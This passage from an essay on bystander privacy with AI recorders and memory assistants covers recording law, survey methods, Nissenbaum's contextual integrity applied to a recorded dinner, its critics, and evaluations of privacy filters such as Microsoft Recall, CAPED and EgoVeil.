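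A rough calculation shows that silence is weak evidence of acceptance. Suppose a wearer records 100 strangers, 40 of whom would mind. Suppose also that one in six notices, as in the soccer crowd, and that one in four of those who notice and mind would act, which is the share of Faklaris and colleagues' interviewees willing to take steps to block a live stream. The wearer should then expect fewer than two objections, and the chance of hearing none is about 18 percent. If only ten of the 100 minded, that chance would be about 65 percent. A hundred encounters without a complaint therefore favor the case where ten mind over the case where 40 do by only about three and a half to one. The rates come from a small study of phones, and people who mind may be quicker to notice, but the wearer would need to know both rates before drawing any conclusion from a lack of complaints.

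### The written norms

Some norms that protect bystanders are already written into law. American law on recording conversations is based on consent. The federal Wiretap Act (18 U.S.C. § 2511) lets a private person record a conversation if that person takes part in it or if one participant has agreed beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The wearer of a recording device can therefore usually record a conversation partner without that partner's consent. The Act does protect people from a device that nobody in the conversation has agreed to, such as a recorder left running on the table after its owner has gone to the bar, but only if they could justifiably expect that nobody was intercepting their words. That expectation is doubtful for loud talk in a café.

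Roughly a dozen states are stricter. Section 632 of the California Penal Code makes it a crime to record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone in it. A conversation does not count as confidential if the participants could reasonably expect others to overhear or record it. Several people in the Seattle cafés already expected cameras to record them whenever they were in public. If recorders spread and enough people come to expect the same of microphones, the law could protect fewer conversations.

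Washington, where those cafés are, also requires everyone's consent to record a private conversation. But under section 9.73.030 of the state's code, a person obtains consent by announcing the recording to everyone in a reasonably effective way, provided that the recording includes the announcement. Anyone who then keeps talking has legally consented. The law therefore treats notice as permission, even when people keep quiet about an objection to avoid a scene.

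The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation governs the processing of personal data, but Article 2 exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the scope of the same exemption in the regulation's predecessor. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose windows had been broken several times, had fixed a camera under the eaves of his house. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The system recorded no sound and overwrote its disk when it was full, and only Ryneš could access it. After somebody fired a catapult at a window, he gave the police footage that led to two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording.

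The court held that the exemption did not cover a camera that monitored even part of a public space, because it pointed outward from the owner's private setting. It did not forbid the camera, and it noted that the law could take into account the owner's interest in protecting his property and family. The judgment concerned a fixed camera, but its reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to one worn down the street. The wearer would need a lawful ground, such as a legitimate interest that bystanders' rights do not override, and would in principle have to inform people and respond to their requests for copies or deletion. Ryneš's system had a short retention time and a single authorized user, features that makers of personal recorders emphasize, but it still fell outside the exemption.

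Under Recital 18 of the regulation, the exemption also doesn't cover companies that provide the means for household processing. A company that transcribes a dinner party therefore falls within the regulation even if the host who recorded it at home does not. Other laws can still apply to the host, such as Section 201 of the German Criminal Code, which makes it a crime to record another person's private speech without authorization.

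| Written norm | Transmission principle | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | With the agreement of at least one participant, who may be the recorder | The other participants' wishes; later use of a lawful recording; silent video |
| California, section 632 | With the agreement of every participant | Talk that others could be expected to overhear; images; conclusions drawn later |
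| Washington, section 9.73.030 | After an announcement that everyone can hear | People who object but stay and talk |
| European household exemption, as limited in *Ryneš* | No data protection conditions, as long as the activity stays within the private sphere | Guests at home, as far as the host's own conduct is concerned |

The American rules in the table govern the moment of recording, but the people who filled in Iachello and colleagues' cards cared most about somebody replaying the conversation later. A recording can therefore be lawful and still breach an informational norm. The European rules also cover storage and use, but they depend on bystanders exercising rights over records they may not know exist.

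### Sampling bystanders for a new device

Developers can adapt the card method to find out what bystanders will accept from an AI recorder. The card should describe what the device would have done with the conversation that has just ended, including what a language model would have stored about the other person. People will give a more considered answer to "She is at a clinic on Thursdays" than to "the assistant may create summaries". The card can include separate questions about the wearer, the company and, where it matters, an employer. Some people will accept a recording only if asked first, so the card should present each flow with and without a prior request.

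Iachello and colleagues found two weaknesses in the method. Their three proxies were graduate students and researchers aged 27 to 31, and the respondents resembled them. One proxy also felt unable to hand out cards at a medical visit or while trying on clothes, situations in which a bystander may care most. The team recommends recruiting a varied group of proxies. When handing over a card would be inappropriate, the proxy should give it to the person later, or note the setting and the reason so that the analyst knows what is missing.

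The small sample is another limit. Thirty of the 41 respondents, or 73 percent, rated being told as important, with a margin of error of about 14 points even if they were a random sample. Each proxy collected only about 14 answers, because one person can talk to only so many new people. At that rate, collecting 300 answers would take 22 proxies.

The café method, using a dummy device that records nothing, suits strangers better. It works best if the interviewer approaches people by a fixed rule, such as every third table, whether or not they seem to have noticed the device. Denning and colleagues suggest extending the method to workplaces, playgrounds, gyms and bars, where power, children, dress or drink change what people mind. The analyst should record separately how many people noticed the device, how many minded once they understood it, and how many would have spoken up. Massimi, Truong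 and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding Recording Technologies in Everyday Life*, point out that participants in such research usually know about the recorder because the researchers told them, so a study that starts with an explanation can't measure how many people would have noticed it themselves.

A survey like the one in *Mind the Gap* can then test particular conditions on a larger sample. If researchers recruited everyone from one population and randomly assigned each person the role of wearer or bystander, they could tell whether the gap comes from the role or from the kind of person who joins a smart-glasses forum. Each country needs its own sample, because English and Chinese commenters saw the same camera very differently.

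None of these methods shows what bystanders do when refusing is easy. A trial could find out by giving each conversation partner, before any recording starts, a card with a code that lets them refuse or later delete the recording without telling the wearer. If far more people used the code than objected aloud, the difference would be an estimate of how many people stay silent out of politeness. *See Me If You Can* (2026) notes that most existing tools make bystanders opt out, and it reports interviews with 18 wearers and bystanders about a protocol for camera glasses that protects everyone unless they opt in. A bolder trial would use that default. With a watch recorder such as Apple's Siri Recap, the developer could count how many of the wearer's companions say yes when a shrug or a change of subject leaves them out of the record.

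## Judging flows that break a norm or have none

Surveys can show what most people accept, but a majority can be wrong, or may accept a flow only because they are tired of objecting. When a flow breaks a norm, or no norm covers it, Nissenbaum's procedure starts with a presumption in favor of established norms. The analyst then considers how the flow affects people's interests, whether it fits ethical and political principles, and whether it serves the purposes of the context.

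Suppose four friends have dinner together every month, and one of them, Joan, wears a recorder. The company that makes it transcribes the conversation, stores the transcript on its servers and lets Joan search it for as long as she keeps her account. One night Peter says he sometimes wishes he had never had children. May Joan keep a record that lets her find that sentence five years later?

The old freedom to remember what others say doesn't settle whether Joan may keep a searchable transcript, just as it doesn't settle whether a patient may record a doctor. The flow from Peter to her archive therefore looks like a lacuna, a flow that no norm covers. The flow to the company looks like a breach, because friends don't expect a business to receive what they say at dinner. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider require the same evaluation for both, so analysts can evaluate a flow even if they disagree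 about its label.

### The presumption for established norms

Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favor of an established norm because she considers it "a settled accommodation of diverse interests", though not necessarily the best possible norm. A new practice bears the burden of proof but can meet it. She doesn't make the presumption absolute because many new flows do a lot of good, and because a theory that always favored custom could be used to describe people's norms but not to judge them.

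The established practice at Joan's table is that people remember the gist of a conversation, forget the wording and later disagree about who said what. Nobody negotiated this practice, because until recently there was no alternative, so it is less clearly a settled compromise than medical confidentiality, which doctors have sworn to uphold for centuries. But people do rely on it, as Peter did when he decided what to say. Joan therefore has to justify departing from it, though she doesn't need as strong a justification as a hospital would need for sharing its patients' records.

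### Who gains and who loses

The evaluation of interests covers benefits, drawbacks and risks for everyone affected, and any shift in power between them. Aeon's *If memory is precious to you then go ahead and record everything!* argues for Joan's side on the grounds that memory gives people pleasure, supports their identity and helps them make decisions. People already value their photographs and message logs for these reasons, and a record of everything else would have the same kind of value. Software could find passages and cut highlights, so people wouldn't have to replay the whole record.

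The comparison with message logs is weaker than it seems. Peter has his own copy of any messages he exchanges with Joan, and he knows when he types them that they will be kept. He has no copy of a recorded dinner conversation, and he may have had no warning that it would be recorded.

Joan's interest is much stronger if she is losing her memory. In a 2017 talk, Tom Gruber, one of the creators of Apple's Siri, suggested that for people with dementia an AI memory could make the difference between "a life of isolation and a life of dignity and connection". He was describing a hope, not the result of a trial. *Against AI-improved Personal Memory*, a book chapter on his proposal, disputes most of his arguments and warns of privacy risks to users and other people. Still, a person who cannot remember who came to dinner has more at stake than one who wants to look up a restaurant. Joan probably needs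 a list of who was there and what they planned, which doesn't require Peter's exact words about his children.

A recording can also protect someone whom others would not believe. If a friend threatens Joan, or denies having borrowed money from her, the transcript may be her only evidence.

Anita Allen, a philosopher and law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, saw both gains and dangers in lifelogging long before language models could search the records. In *Dredging Up the Past* (Allen, 2008), lifelogging seems as innocent as home movies as long as people keep the record for their own use. The gains she considers include introspection, family history and personal security. But she also foresaw emotional blackmail, exploitation and prosecution, and she found that privacy law at the time put no meaningful limits on unwanted uses.

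Blackmail shows why the interests are hard to separate. The file that would let Joan prove that someone made a threat would also let her threaten Peter. She wouldn't have to leak anything. Peter would only need to know that she could search it for his name. Even if the person with the transcript means no harm, they tend to win arguments about what somebody promised, including when the transcript is wrong. Giving all four friends a copy would remove Joan's advantage but put Peter's remark in four accounts instead of one.

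The company gains a store of intimate conversations that others may be able to access. The commentary *Lifelogging under fascism* points out that laws such as the American CLOUD Act let police obtain data from a service provider without involving the user, and often without telling them. Peter, who isn't a user, would be even less likely to find out.

Judged on interests alone, Joan's everyday archive does badly, because she gains some convenience while Peter bears most of the risk. If she had memory loss or faced a threat, she would benefit enough from the archive to change the result.

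### Forgetting and free talk

The evaluation of principles covers values such as autonomy, justice, fairness, liberty and democracy. Joan can appeal to liberty, because the evening was part of her life too, and to justice if she needs evidence. Peter can appeal to fairness, because he can neither see nor correct what the archive says about him.

Autonomy supports both of them. In *Remembering Me*, Burkell (2016) calls forgetting a psychological necessity, because people make sense of their lives by dropping some things and stressing others. She told Western News (2017), "We need to be allowed to forget." In five years, Peter may be a devoted father who barely recalls saying the sentence. Joan needs to forget it too if she is to see him as he is then. Allen had almost the opposite worry about users, that lifelogging might make them self-absorbed and lead them to overvalue the passing details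 of their lives.

The argument from forgetting is weak against a transcript that nobody opens, because it reminds nobody of anything. Most of Joan's archive would sit unread, and she would forget the dinners much as she does now. The argument is stronger against an assistant that brings up old remarks on its own or compiles the highlights that the Aeon essay recommends. Then the software selects what Joan remembers about Peter, without a friend's sense of which remarks to let go.

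Recording conversations bears on democracy because people often try out opinions on friends before defending them in public, and abandon many of them. If a company that must answer legal demands keeps a record of every attempt, cautious people will try out fewer. Allen listed social control by government among the dangers of lifelogs. Nautilus' *What Searchable Speech Will Do To You*, which is fairly enthusiastic about searching one's own speech like email, expects recording to spread through "willing and allowing". That also raises a concern about autonomy, since Peter may never do more than allow it.

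### What friendship is for

The evaluation of purposes is the most distinctive part of Nissenbaum's theory. Medical confidentiality passes this test because it protects public health as well as the individual patient. The duty to report certain diseases, even against a patient's wishes, also passes.

Friendship has purposes too, though people rarely write them down. Friends keep each other company, help each other and tell each other things they would not tell most people. If Peter starts to speak guardedly at dinner because of the record, it has damaged the conversation it was meant to preserve. How likely this is remains uncertain. The answers on Iachello and colleagues' cards suggest that many friends would tolerate Joan keeping a record if she did not share it. But the respondents were imagining a device that replayed audio, not a searchable record of years of dinners.

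Remembering is also part of friendship. Joan ought to ask Peter how his father's operation went, and a record that reminds her to ask serves their friendship. A friend with dementia may need such a record to keep coming to dinner at all. Once a friend makes threats, the purposes that justified confidentiality between them no longer apply, so Joan does not harm friendship by keeping the evidence.

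An analyst could reasonably conclude that Joan may keep a short record of plans and people if her friends know about it, and may keep a recording of a friend's threat even if that friend doesn't know about it. The analyst could reject the full archive on the company's servers because Joan gains little from it and the company has no role in the friends' conversation. Someone who gives more weight to Joan's liberty, or less to Peter's unease, could approve the archive if it stayed on her own device. Nissenbaum does not say how to weigh these considerations, so her framework does not settle the disagreement.

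Other cases are easier. Zimmer applied the same procedure to a Danish graduate student, Emil Kirkegaard, who in 2016 published data from nearly 70,000 profiles on the dating site OkCupid, including usernames and answers to questions about sex and drugs. Kirkegaard defended the release by saying that the "Data is already public". Zimmer found that it broke the site's norms, brought its users no benefit and worked against the site's purposes. All the evaluations counted against the release, so their relative weights didn't matter.

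### Does the theory protect bad customs?

A presumption in favor of established norms protects the people who have benefited from them. Nissenbaum anticipates the complaint that practices become established because powerful people favor them. She answers that a clear-eyed evaluation is as likely as any other method to expose "the tyranny of convention".

Her reply holds only if someone carries out the evaluation, but the analysis ends as soon as a flow conforms to a norm. Suppose Joan's circle has an unspoken rule never to mention that one of its members hits his wife. If Joan's recorder captures a remark about the violence and she takes the recording to the police, she breaks the rule, which triggers the evaluation, and it should find her disclosure justified. If everyone keeps quiet, the flows conform and nobody examines the rule.

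Other critics have noticed this gap. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that norm-based analysis misses the needs of vulnerable people, and Ibo van de Poel, who asks about technology that deepens an injustice without violating any established norm. To address the gap, an analyst should also evaluate flows that conform to a norm when the people affected had little say in it, though this adds work. Nissenbaum's theory allows this, since she wants it to be able to judge established norms as well as new practices.

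### When everyone has a recorder

The opposite worry is that norms change too easily. Recording at dinner might breach a norm at first, but if recorders spread and people come to expect them, a later survey could find that most respondents regard it as normal. The flow would then conform to the norm, and the analysis would end there. The Apple Watch has already brought recording to the mass market, and in tests reported in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026), it picked up conversations that its wearer wasn't part of. Nissenbaum conceded in her 2010 book that her framework appeared to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice", but she hoped that social contexts were robust enough to stop such shifts.

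One answer is that expecting a practice is different from thinking it right, and some evidence supports this. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes a survey of 598 people by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi on who should receive AI's inferences and predictions about a person. Respondents who felt more resigned about their digital privacy rated these flows as less appropriate, which surprised the researchers. So the resignation in some comments about the Looki camera does not necessarily lead to approval. At the same symposium, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty reported interviews with 19 high school students who were mostly comfortable with the software their schools required, though about half were uneasy about monitoring. Because the students had to use the software, their comfort may have been compliance.

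A survey can ask people separately whether they expect an information flow, whether they find it acceptable, and whether they could have refused it. Running the survey before a product spreads and each year afterwards gives later analysts a baseline that the manufacturer did not create.

A baseline isn't enough on its own, because norms sometimes change for good reasons. Friends who once objected to cameras at parties may have learned that the pictures did no harm. The better safeguard is to judge the flow by the purposes of its context. Even if every dinner guest wears a recorder, the analyst can still ask whether friends confide in each other less than before. Purposes can change too, but more slowly than habits, and a company has less influence over what people want from their friends than over what they are used to.

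### Dinner with a colleague

Contexts overlap. If Peter also works with Joan, his complaint about their manager belongs to both friendship and the office, which have different rules about who may hear it. Nissenbaum's 2010 book offers no general solution to such conflicts and leaves them to case-by-case judgment.

A general assistant raises a related difficulty because, like a telephone, it belongs to no context of its own. An analyst can still judge the flow by the norms of the context the information came from and the one it enters. Here those are the dinner and perhaps a performance review that Joan is writing with the assistant's help. If the norms conflict, it seems sensible to follow the stricter one until somebody makes the case for the other, since Joan can reveal Peter's complaint later but can't take it back once she has.

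Deciding what role the assistant plays is harder. Participants in the 2026 symposium worried that the word "agent" hides who is acting and whose interests the software serves. If the assistant acts for Joan, her duties as a friend should govern it. If it also collects material for its maker, then the maker is a recipient, and the duties of a friend don't describe what the assistant is doing.

### Contextual integrity in court

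Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, makes the most detailed case against the theory. He imagines a neutral judge applying it to disputes between companies that collect data and people who object, and predicts that over many years the companies would win.

He first argues that the judge has to weigh freedom, democracy, efficiency, security, wealth and other values, none of which has an agreed meaning or rank. Opposite rulings would therefore often both be defensible, and few violations would be clear-cut. By contrast, a company that never disclosed a practice has plainly broken a consent rule.

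The context is just as open to dispute. Nissenbaum has compared searching with Google to doing research in a public library, where patrons expect confidentiality. Google could reply that its users are customers of a service that advertisers pay for. A neutral judge can't adopt the user's description just because it comes from the user. In Joan's case, the company might describe the dinner as a customer using a memory aid, with three other people in the background.

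Vague rules then favor whoever can pay for better lawyers and experts. Companies also take consistent positions from case to case and design the products in which the contexts develop. Their privacy policies may be the only written evidence of what anyone expected. Diamantis adds that the library comparison could backfire. His local library required his driver's license to issue him a card, so Google might claim the right to require one too.

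He thinks the problem worsens over time, because a company can change a practice in steps too small to provoke a lawsuit, and each step becomes the norm against which a judge measures the next. If a judge wrongly blocks a flow, the company can alter it slightly and try again, but if a judge wrongly permits one, people get used to it and the new norm protects it. Precedents help little, because a ruling about one context offers little guidance on another.

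The library example is the weakest part of this argument. A library checks identity so that it can get its books back. Search engines don't lend anything, so an analyst who considers the purpose of the norm would not apply it to them.

Diamantis also claims that weighing more values must make a decision less determinate. That is true only if the values conflict. They didn't in the OkCupid case, but they do over Joan's archive, so his point applies there.

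The strongest step in his argument is that mistakes have unequal effects. Suppose judges wrongly approve a harmful flow one time in ten, and each ruling is independent. A company that defends five versions of the flow in turn has a 41 percent chance of at least one wrong approval, and ten versions raise the chance to 65 percent. But this step is hard to reconcile with what he says about precedent. If rulings bind so little, another user can sue over the practice that the company just defended. His ratchet therefore works only if people's habits change before that user sues, which makes it a version of the problem of drift.

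Diamantis doesn't claim that another theory would do better. He says the law's present reliance on notice and choice has given companies nearly free rein, and he allows that contextual integrity might erode privacy more slowly than its rivals. He considers three repairs: defining contexts from one party's point of view, ranking the values, and banning some practices outright whatever people have come to accept. He doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity, which seems too skeptical about the bans. Nissenbaum holds that substantive dos and don'ts define appropriate flows, and a rule that no company may use friends' recorded talk for advertising would be one of them. Judges applying that rule also wouldn't have to decide what kind of context a dinner is.

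When a developer evaluates a product before release, no opposing lawyer challenges the evaluation, and the company has an interest in a favorable answer. The developer should at least write down the context as Peter would describe it, not only as Joan or the company would.

### Thin uses of the theory

Researchers who test language models often stop before the evaluation of interests, principles and purposes. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine works that applied contextual integrity to language models. Seven of them described flows with all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow, while the rest used secrecy, leakage, minimization or legal compliance. None measured models against what Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept as privacy norms, and none carried out the evaluation.

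The nine works used laws or people's preferences in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that taking a stranger's picture on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. They treat survey answers as a starting point, because a norm can serve everyone even if some people dislike it, as with disease reporting. They also found that none of the nine checked whether a model's answers changed when researchers reworded the question or reordered the options. Their own paper on auditing, *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024), proposes a metric for assessing the flows that models treat as appropriate.

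Part of the complaint is about what the papers claim to measure. Three of the nine deliberately left the legitimacy of norms outside their scope, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept partial uses of the theory as long as researchers don't claim to measure more than they do. But whether a test covers legitimacy affects how to read its score. If a model scores well on a test that leaves legitimacy out, its answers match a statute, the judgments of a panel of annotators or, in the case of CIMemories, labels that another model produced. If those are wrong, the model could match them perfectly and still reveal what it shouldn't.

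Their alternative is for researchers, officials and industry to deliberate over norms, but nobody could do that for thousands of test items. A team could instead evaluate a few kinds of flow thoroughly, such as health facts going to landlords or friends' remarks going to employers, and use those judgments to label individual items.

### Consent and data minimization

Data protection law includes two simpler alternatives to contextual integrity. Under a consent standard, Joan may keep the record if the people in it agree. Under data minimization, she or the company must state a purpose and keep only the data needed for that purpose. The European regulation defines data minimization as keeping data "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary".

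| Case | Consent | Data minimization | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan keeps every dinner for years on the company's servers, and all four friends agreed once | Yes | Yes, if the purpose is to remember everything | Doubtful, because of the company's role and the people the friends talk about |
| Joan has early dementia, her friends know, and the record holds only names and plans | Yes, if all agree | Yes | Yes |
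| Joan secretly records a friend who is threatening her | No | Yes, for the threat itself | Yes |
| The company uses the talk to choose advertisements | Yes, if everyone accepted terms that allow it | Depends on whether advertising counts as a purpose | No |

Consent is the easiest standard to check, which is its main advantage in court, but it works badly at a dinner table. Peter may agree to be recorded because refusing would spoil the evening, and his children, whom his remark is about, are not there to be asked. If the only notice is a recording light, he may not know he is being recorded. Nissenbaum keeps consent as one transmission principle among many, so an analyst can require it at the table without treating it as sufficient.

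Data minimization handles Joan's dementia better because it focuses on what she needs. But it depends on the purpose the company states. If that purpose is to remember a user's whole life, nearly every word is necessary. Nissenbaum also rejects data minimization as a definition of privacy, since she sees "no presumption in favor of hoarding, holding, or stopping flow". If the record left out everything about Peter's father, Joan would be unable to ask about the operation, and nobody's privacy would improve.

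Noah Apthorpe, a computer scientist at Colgate University, argued at the 2026 symposium that analysts should use minimization and contextual integrity together because companies get around them in different ways. A company can get around contextual integrity through what he calls context gaming, shaping users' expectations until a questionable flow looks normal. It might, for instance, market a recorder as a diary. It can get around minimization by inflating the purpose of the recording. When analysts use both standards, the company selling the diary still has to explain under minimization why it uploads every word to a server, and a company that claims to need every word still has to explain under contextual integrity why it is recording a dinner among friends.

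## Limiting what is captured and kept

A company can't leak or hand over a sentence that its product never recorded, so the safest time to stop an unwanted flow is before storage. The maker of Joan's recorder could switch it off in certain places, discard certain kinds of content, or record only her voice. Keeping everything and restricting who may use the record later would protect people less, because the record would still exist.

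Any of these designs can fail in two ways, by keeping something it should have stopped or by stopping something harmless that the user needed. A filter's recall is the share of sensitive items it stops, and its precision is the share of stopped items that were sensitive. The two failures often affect different people. Joan will notice if her assistant forgets an appointment, but a colleague whose clinic visit stays in the archive may never find out.

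### Filters for places, patterns and tasks

The simplest filters switch a camera off. *EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes two from earlier research. PlaceAvoider learns which places its user considers sensitive, and PrivacEye closes a camera's shutter when the scene and the wearer's eye movements suggest a private situation. Both automate what the students with lifelogging cameras did by hand when they paused recording before entering a bathroom. Closing the shutter means there is no recording to leak, but it also loses everything else in view. A filter for places can't help when privacy depends on a detail, such as a letter on a café table.

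The version of Recall that Microsoft planned to launch in 2024 kept its screenshots in an unencrypted database. After criticism, Microsoft encrypted the data, isolated it from other software and made users sign in with Windows Hello, its face, fingerprint or PIN check, according to It's FOSS. It also added a filter, on by default, that should skip screens showing card numbers, passwords or Social Security numbers.

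The journalist Avram Piltch tested the filter twice. In his first test, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*, it worked on only two shopping sites. TweakTown's *Windows 11's Recall feature isn't supposed to screenshot your credit card details* recounts that it missed a card number in Notepad next to the words "Capital One Visa", a username and password in a text file, and a web form that asked for card details. When he tested it again for The Register, after the public release in April 2025, the filter usually worked if a word such as "password" was on the screen, according to PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*. Without such a word, Recall could still store the secret, and It's FOSS adds that it kept bank homepages and account balances. A few hand-picked cases aren't enough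 to estimate a catch rate, but they show that the filter relied more on the words around a number than on the number itself.

For Microsoft Recall, failing to filter out a secret is a worse error than filtering out something harmless, because Recall's purpose is to make everything searchable. The BL:UF reports that a researcher got into the rebuilt version with an ordinary Windows login, which Microsoft says is how the feature should work. Huculak describes an alternative, Project Pantheon, that avoids the problem but can't find anything the user didn't think to save.

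A filter can do much better on the cases its designer built it for. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a filter for assistants that watch a shared screen. On 480 invented screens of the kind software developers use, it removed 889 of 968 secrets and personal details (92 percent), while Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, removed 58 percent. On types of screen not used in development, the filter removed 97 percent of secrets and personal details, but also nearly a quarter of the text the assistant needed for its task. In a separate test with disguised text, it caught 83 percent of personal numbers but only 15 percent of everything else, less than Presidio's 24 percent.

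*CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that runs on a phone and edits each screenshot before a remote AI agent sees it, hiding private information the current task doesn't require. If the user asks the agent to send a beach photo to Bob, the filter puts the same placeholder for Bob's name in the request and on the screen, so the agent can find the right contact without learning the name. It leaves the beach photos visible and masks other people's messages and pictures. In 28 tasks with planted private details, the filter reduced a weighted leakage score from 0.77 to 0.27. But on 116 ordinary tasks, the agent completed 64 with the filter and 77 without it. When the filter doesn't recognize an app, it treats the screen as public, which keeps the agent working but could expose everything on the screen of an unfamiliar health app.

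Task relevance is close to what survey respondents cared about most, but it is hard to apply to a recorder that runs all day. Like data minimization, it works only when the recording has a definite purpose, and Joan's recorder at dinner has only the open-ended purpose of remembering.

### An audit built on the theory's questions

One alternative is to infer what each user would accept. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents software that monitors a person's screen and writes short statements about them, such as "User is learning to play guitar", each with a confidence score. These statements form a General User Model, which other programs can use to give more personal help. An Audit module based on Nissenbaum's theory controls what may enter the model.

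The software first turns screenshots into text. The module then searches existing statements for any related to the new observation. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a computer science professor who types his password on a bank's website. The search returns statements that he is careful about sharing access credentials and discusses money only with his spouse. A language model then uses these statements as background to answer five questions.

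| Question | Answer for the bank password | Parameter in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Is the user disclosing any new information? | Yes | – |
| What type of data is it? | Banking credentials and account information | Information type |
| Who is the primary subject? | The user | Subject |
| Who is the recipient? | An AI model, with a description of what it does | Recipient |
| Should the data go to the model? | No | The verdict |

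After a "no", the module discards the observation before the software can draw any conclusions from it. The sender is always the user. None of the questions covers the transmission principle, such as how long the model will keep the information or what it may do with it. This matters because the software rarely deletes information. Even a statement whose confidence has fallen to zero stays in the collection, although ordinary searches no longer return it.

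To evaluate the module, 18 participants each built a model from their last 200 emails. They judged the accuracy of a sample of 180 statements from these models, skipping the seven (about 4 percent) that violated their privacy. Participants also read the software's account of what they had shared and with whom, and rated their agreement with it at 6.06 out of 7 on average. No statement contained a card number, phone number or address word for word.

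Two people accounted for five of the seven skipped statements. One was surprised that the model named friends. The other objected to statements based on a phishing email, which seems more like a complaint about accuracy than privacy.

The 4 percent describes only what got past the module, so it doesn't measure the share of private observations the module missed or how much harmless material it blocked. The simpler versions in the study lacked other parts of the software but kept the audit, so we can't tell how many more statements participants would have skipped without it. The high rating is for a summary of past sharing, and people can agree with the summary while disagreeing about what the software should keep.

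### Learning norms from what people have already disclosed

The audit is partly circular because it infers what users would accept from what they have already disclosed. In a second study, five people used an assistant based on the model for five days, and one was uncomfortable with its inferences about sensitive topics. The module had classed these topics as acceptable to save because the participant had viewed them and discussed them with others. Under contextual integrity, that inference is invalid because a flow of information to a friend doesn't establish that software may store it.

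The inferred norms could loosen further as people get used to the assistant. Another participant worried at first about what to say near it but stopped caring after a day. A module that learned from the later days would infer that this person was relaxed about privacy, when they may only have forgotten the software was running. Outsiders could also influence the norms. Shaikh and colleagues warn that spam can plant false statements in the model, and because the module uses those statements, a well-designed email might change what the module lets through.

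The uncomfortable participant suggested that the module should apply stricter standards than a person's behavior implies, and that users should be able to check the module's audits. A developer could set stricter standards by blocking whatever most survey respondents reject and relaxing a rule only when the user explicitly asks. The user's past behavior could then make the filter stricter but never looser.

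*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that infers people's long-term goals from their computer use and reuses the audit. Before the audit, a simpler filter on the user's own computer reads each screenshot and deletes any that match patterns such as card numbers or health record identifiers. Users can also pause recording or exclude particular apps and websites. Fourteen people used Tempo for a week, but the evaluation covered the inferred goals and how people edited them, so it adds little evidence about the audit. The audit seems to run after Tempo sends its screenshots to Google's Gemini model for transcription. If so, it limits what Tempo keeps but not what leaves the computer.

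### Asking the wearer and remembering the answer

EgoVeil relies on choices the user has confirmed. To learn what people find sensitive in a video, Wang and Zhang asked the people who had recorded it. Ten people wore camera glasses in daily life and each recorded about 37 one-minute clips, for a total of 6.1 hours. They then marked every part of the picture they wanted hidden and explained why.

Participants' reasons for hiding something seldom depended on the kind of object. Some hid the address labels on parcels, and others didn't mind showing them. A computer screen was considered private only when it showed something like email. One participant hid their legs because they were shaking, which the participant considered a bad habit. A fixed list of sensitive objects would have missed many of these choices.

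EgoVeil divides each frame into regions, and a vision model describes what each one reveals without access to the wearer's preferences. A second model, trained on other people's choices, compares the description with up to three similar decisions the wearer has made before, then scores keeping the region visible and masking it. If the scores are close, the system asks the wearer and stores the answer for future decisions.

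Wang and Zhang tested the system on each participant in turn, after training it on the other nine. It started with no memory of that person and went through their clips in the order they were recorded. On average, it masked 84 percent of the regions the wearer wanted hidden. Its balanced accuracy, the average of that rate and the share of harmless regions it left unmasked, was 92 percent, which implies that it left more than 99 percent of harmless regions unmasked. Even so, the wearer had marked only 58 percent of the regions it masked, because harmless regions are much more common.

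Another test measured how much remembering a person's past choices helps. The system judged the last fifth of each person's clips several times, each time with access to more of that person's earlier choices.

| On the same final clips | Balanced accuracy | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of the wearer's choices | 56.6% | 25.1% | 3.7% |
| All earlier choices | 95.8% | 92.2% | 39.9% |

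Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, so the system was barely useful on these clips without memory. The largest gain came from adding the clips recorded just before the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing the same desk or parcel again, and a wearer who starts a new job might lose part of that improvement. New users get the weakest protection when they also know least about what the glasses record.

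The system was good at choosing when to ask the wearer. When it could ask about only 5 percent of its decisions, it would have been wrong on 40 percent of those it chose, compared with 16 percent of decisions chosen at random. But with about 16 regions in a frame, a 5 percent rate still means nearly one question for every frame it examines. Wang and Zhang took the answers from the participants' earlier markings, so participants were never interrupted. In Malkin and colleagues' study, people who got repeated requests from a simulated assistant complained about them.

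Masking made the clips somewhat less useful. Two video models answered 150 questions about them, such as where the wearer had left their phone. One got 74 right on the original clips and 64 on the masked ones, and the other went from 83 to 78.

EgoVeil is too slow to run live, so for now the glasses must record everything first and mask it afterwards. Its memory also stores descriptions of what the wearer wanted hidden, such as a shipping label with a name and home address, often with the wearer's reason. Anyone who obtained that memory would learn what the wearer finds sensitive. People in front of the camera have no say, and the system hides them only if the wearer wants it to.

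### What a good filter misses in a day

A filter that catches 84 percent of sensitive screenshots can still miss dozens a day, because a recorder takes so many. At Tempo's sampling rate, 500 screenshots cover about an hour of active use, so an eight-hour day produces 4,000. If 5 percent of them, or 200, show something sensitive, a filter that catches 84.4 percent misses 31. At 92.2 percent it misses 16, and at 25.1 percent it misses 150. To miss no more than one a day, it would have to catch 99.5 percent. EgoVeil's rates are for parts of camera images rather than whole screenshots, so they only illustrate the scale.

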